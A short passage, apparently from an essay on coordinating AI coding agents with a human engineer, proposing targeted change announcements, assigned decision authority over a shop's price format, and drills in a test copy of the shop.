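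Agents could also announce what they are about to do, which would give her information she lacks and time to object. A useful announcement would go to the person affected instead of a whole channel, and would include what will change, when, and who relies on it. Suppose the agents make 60 changes a day and three of them affect another module. At a minute per announcement, hearing about every change would take an hour of her day, compared with three minutes for those three. The agents would need a reliable way to recognise the three, such as a list of the dependencies between modules or tests that expose them.

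Finally, the shop could specify who decides each shared question. For example, the engineer could decide the price format and the second coder could decide everything else in the catalogue. This rule would bring the engineer's authority closer to her responsibility, although the direct evidence for it is weak because the closest experiment used simulated people. The rule would also need a default for when she is away. The second coder could keep the old format until she returns, or make the change in a copy of the shop that no customer uses.

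The shop could also use that copy as an easy way to test whether these changes work. Once a month, someone could alter a format there and time how long the team takes to notice. But if the results went into the engineer's performance review, she would have a reason to watch the copy more closely than the shop itself.
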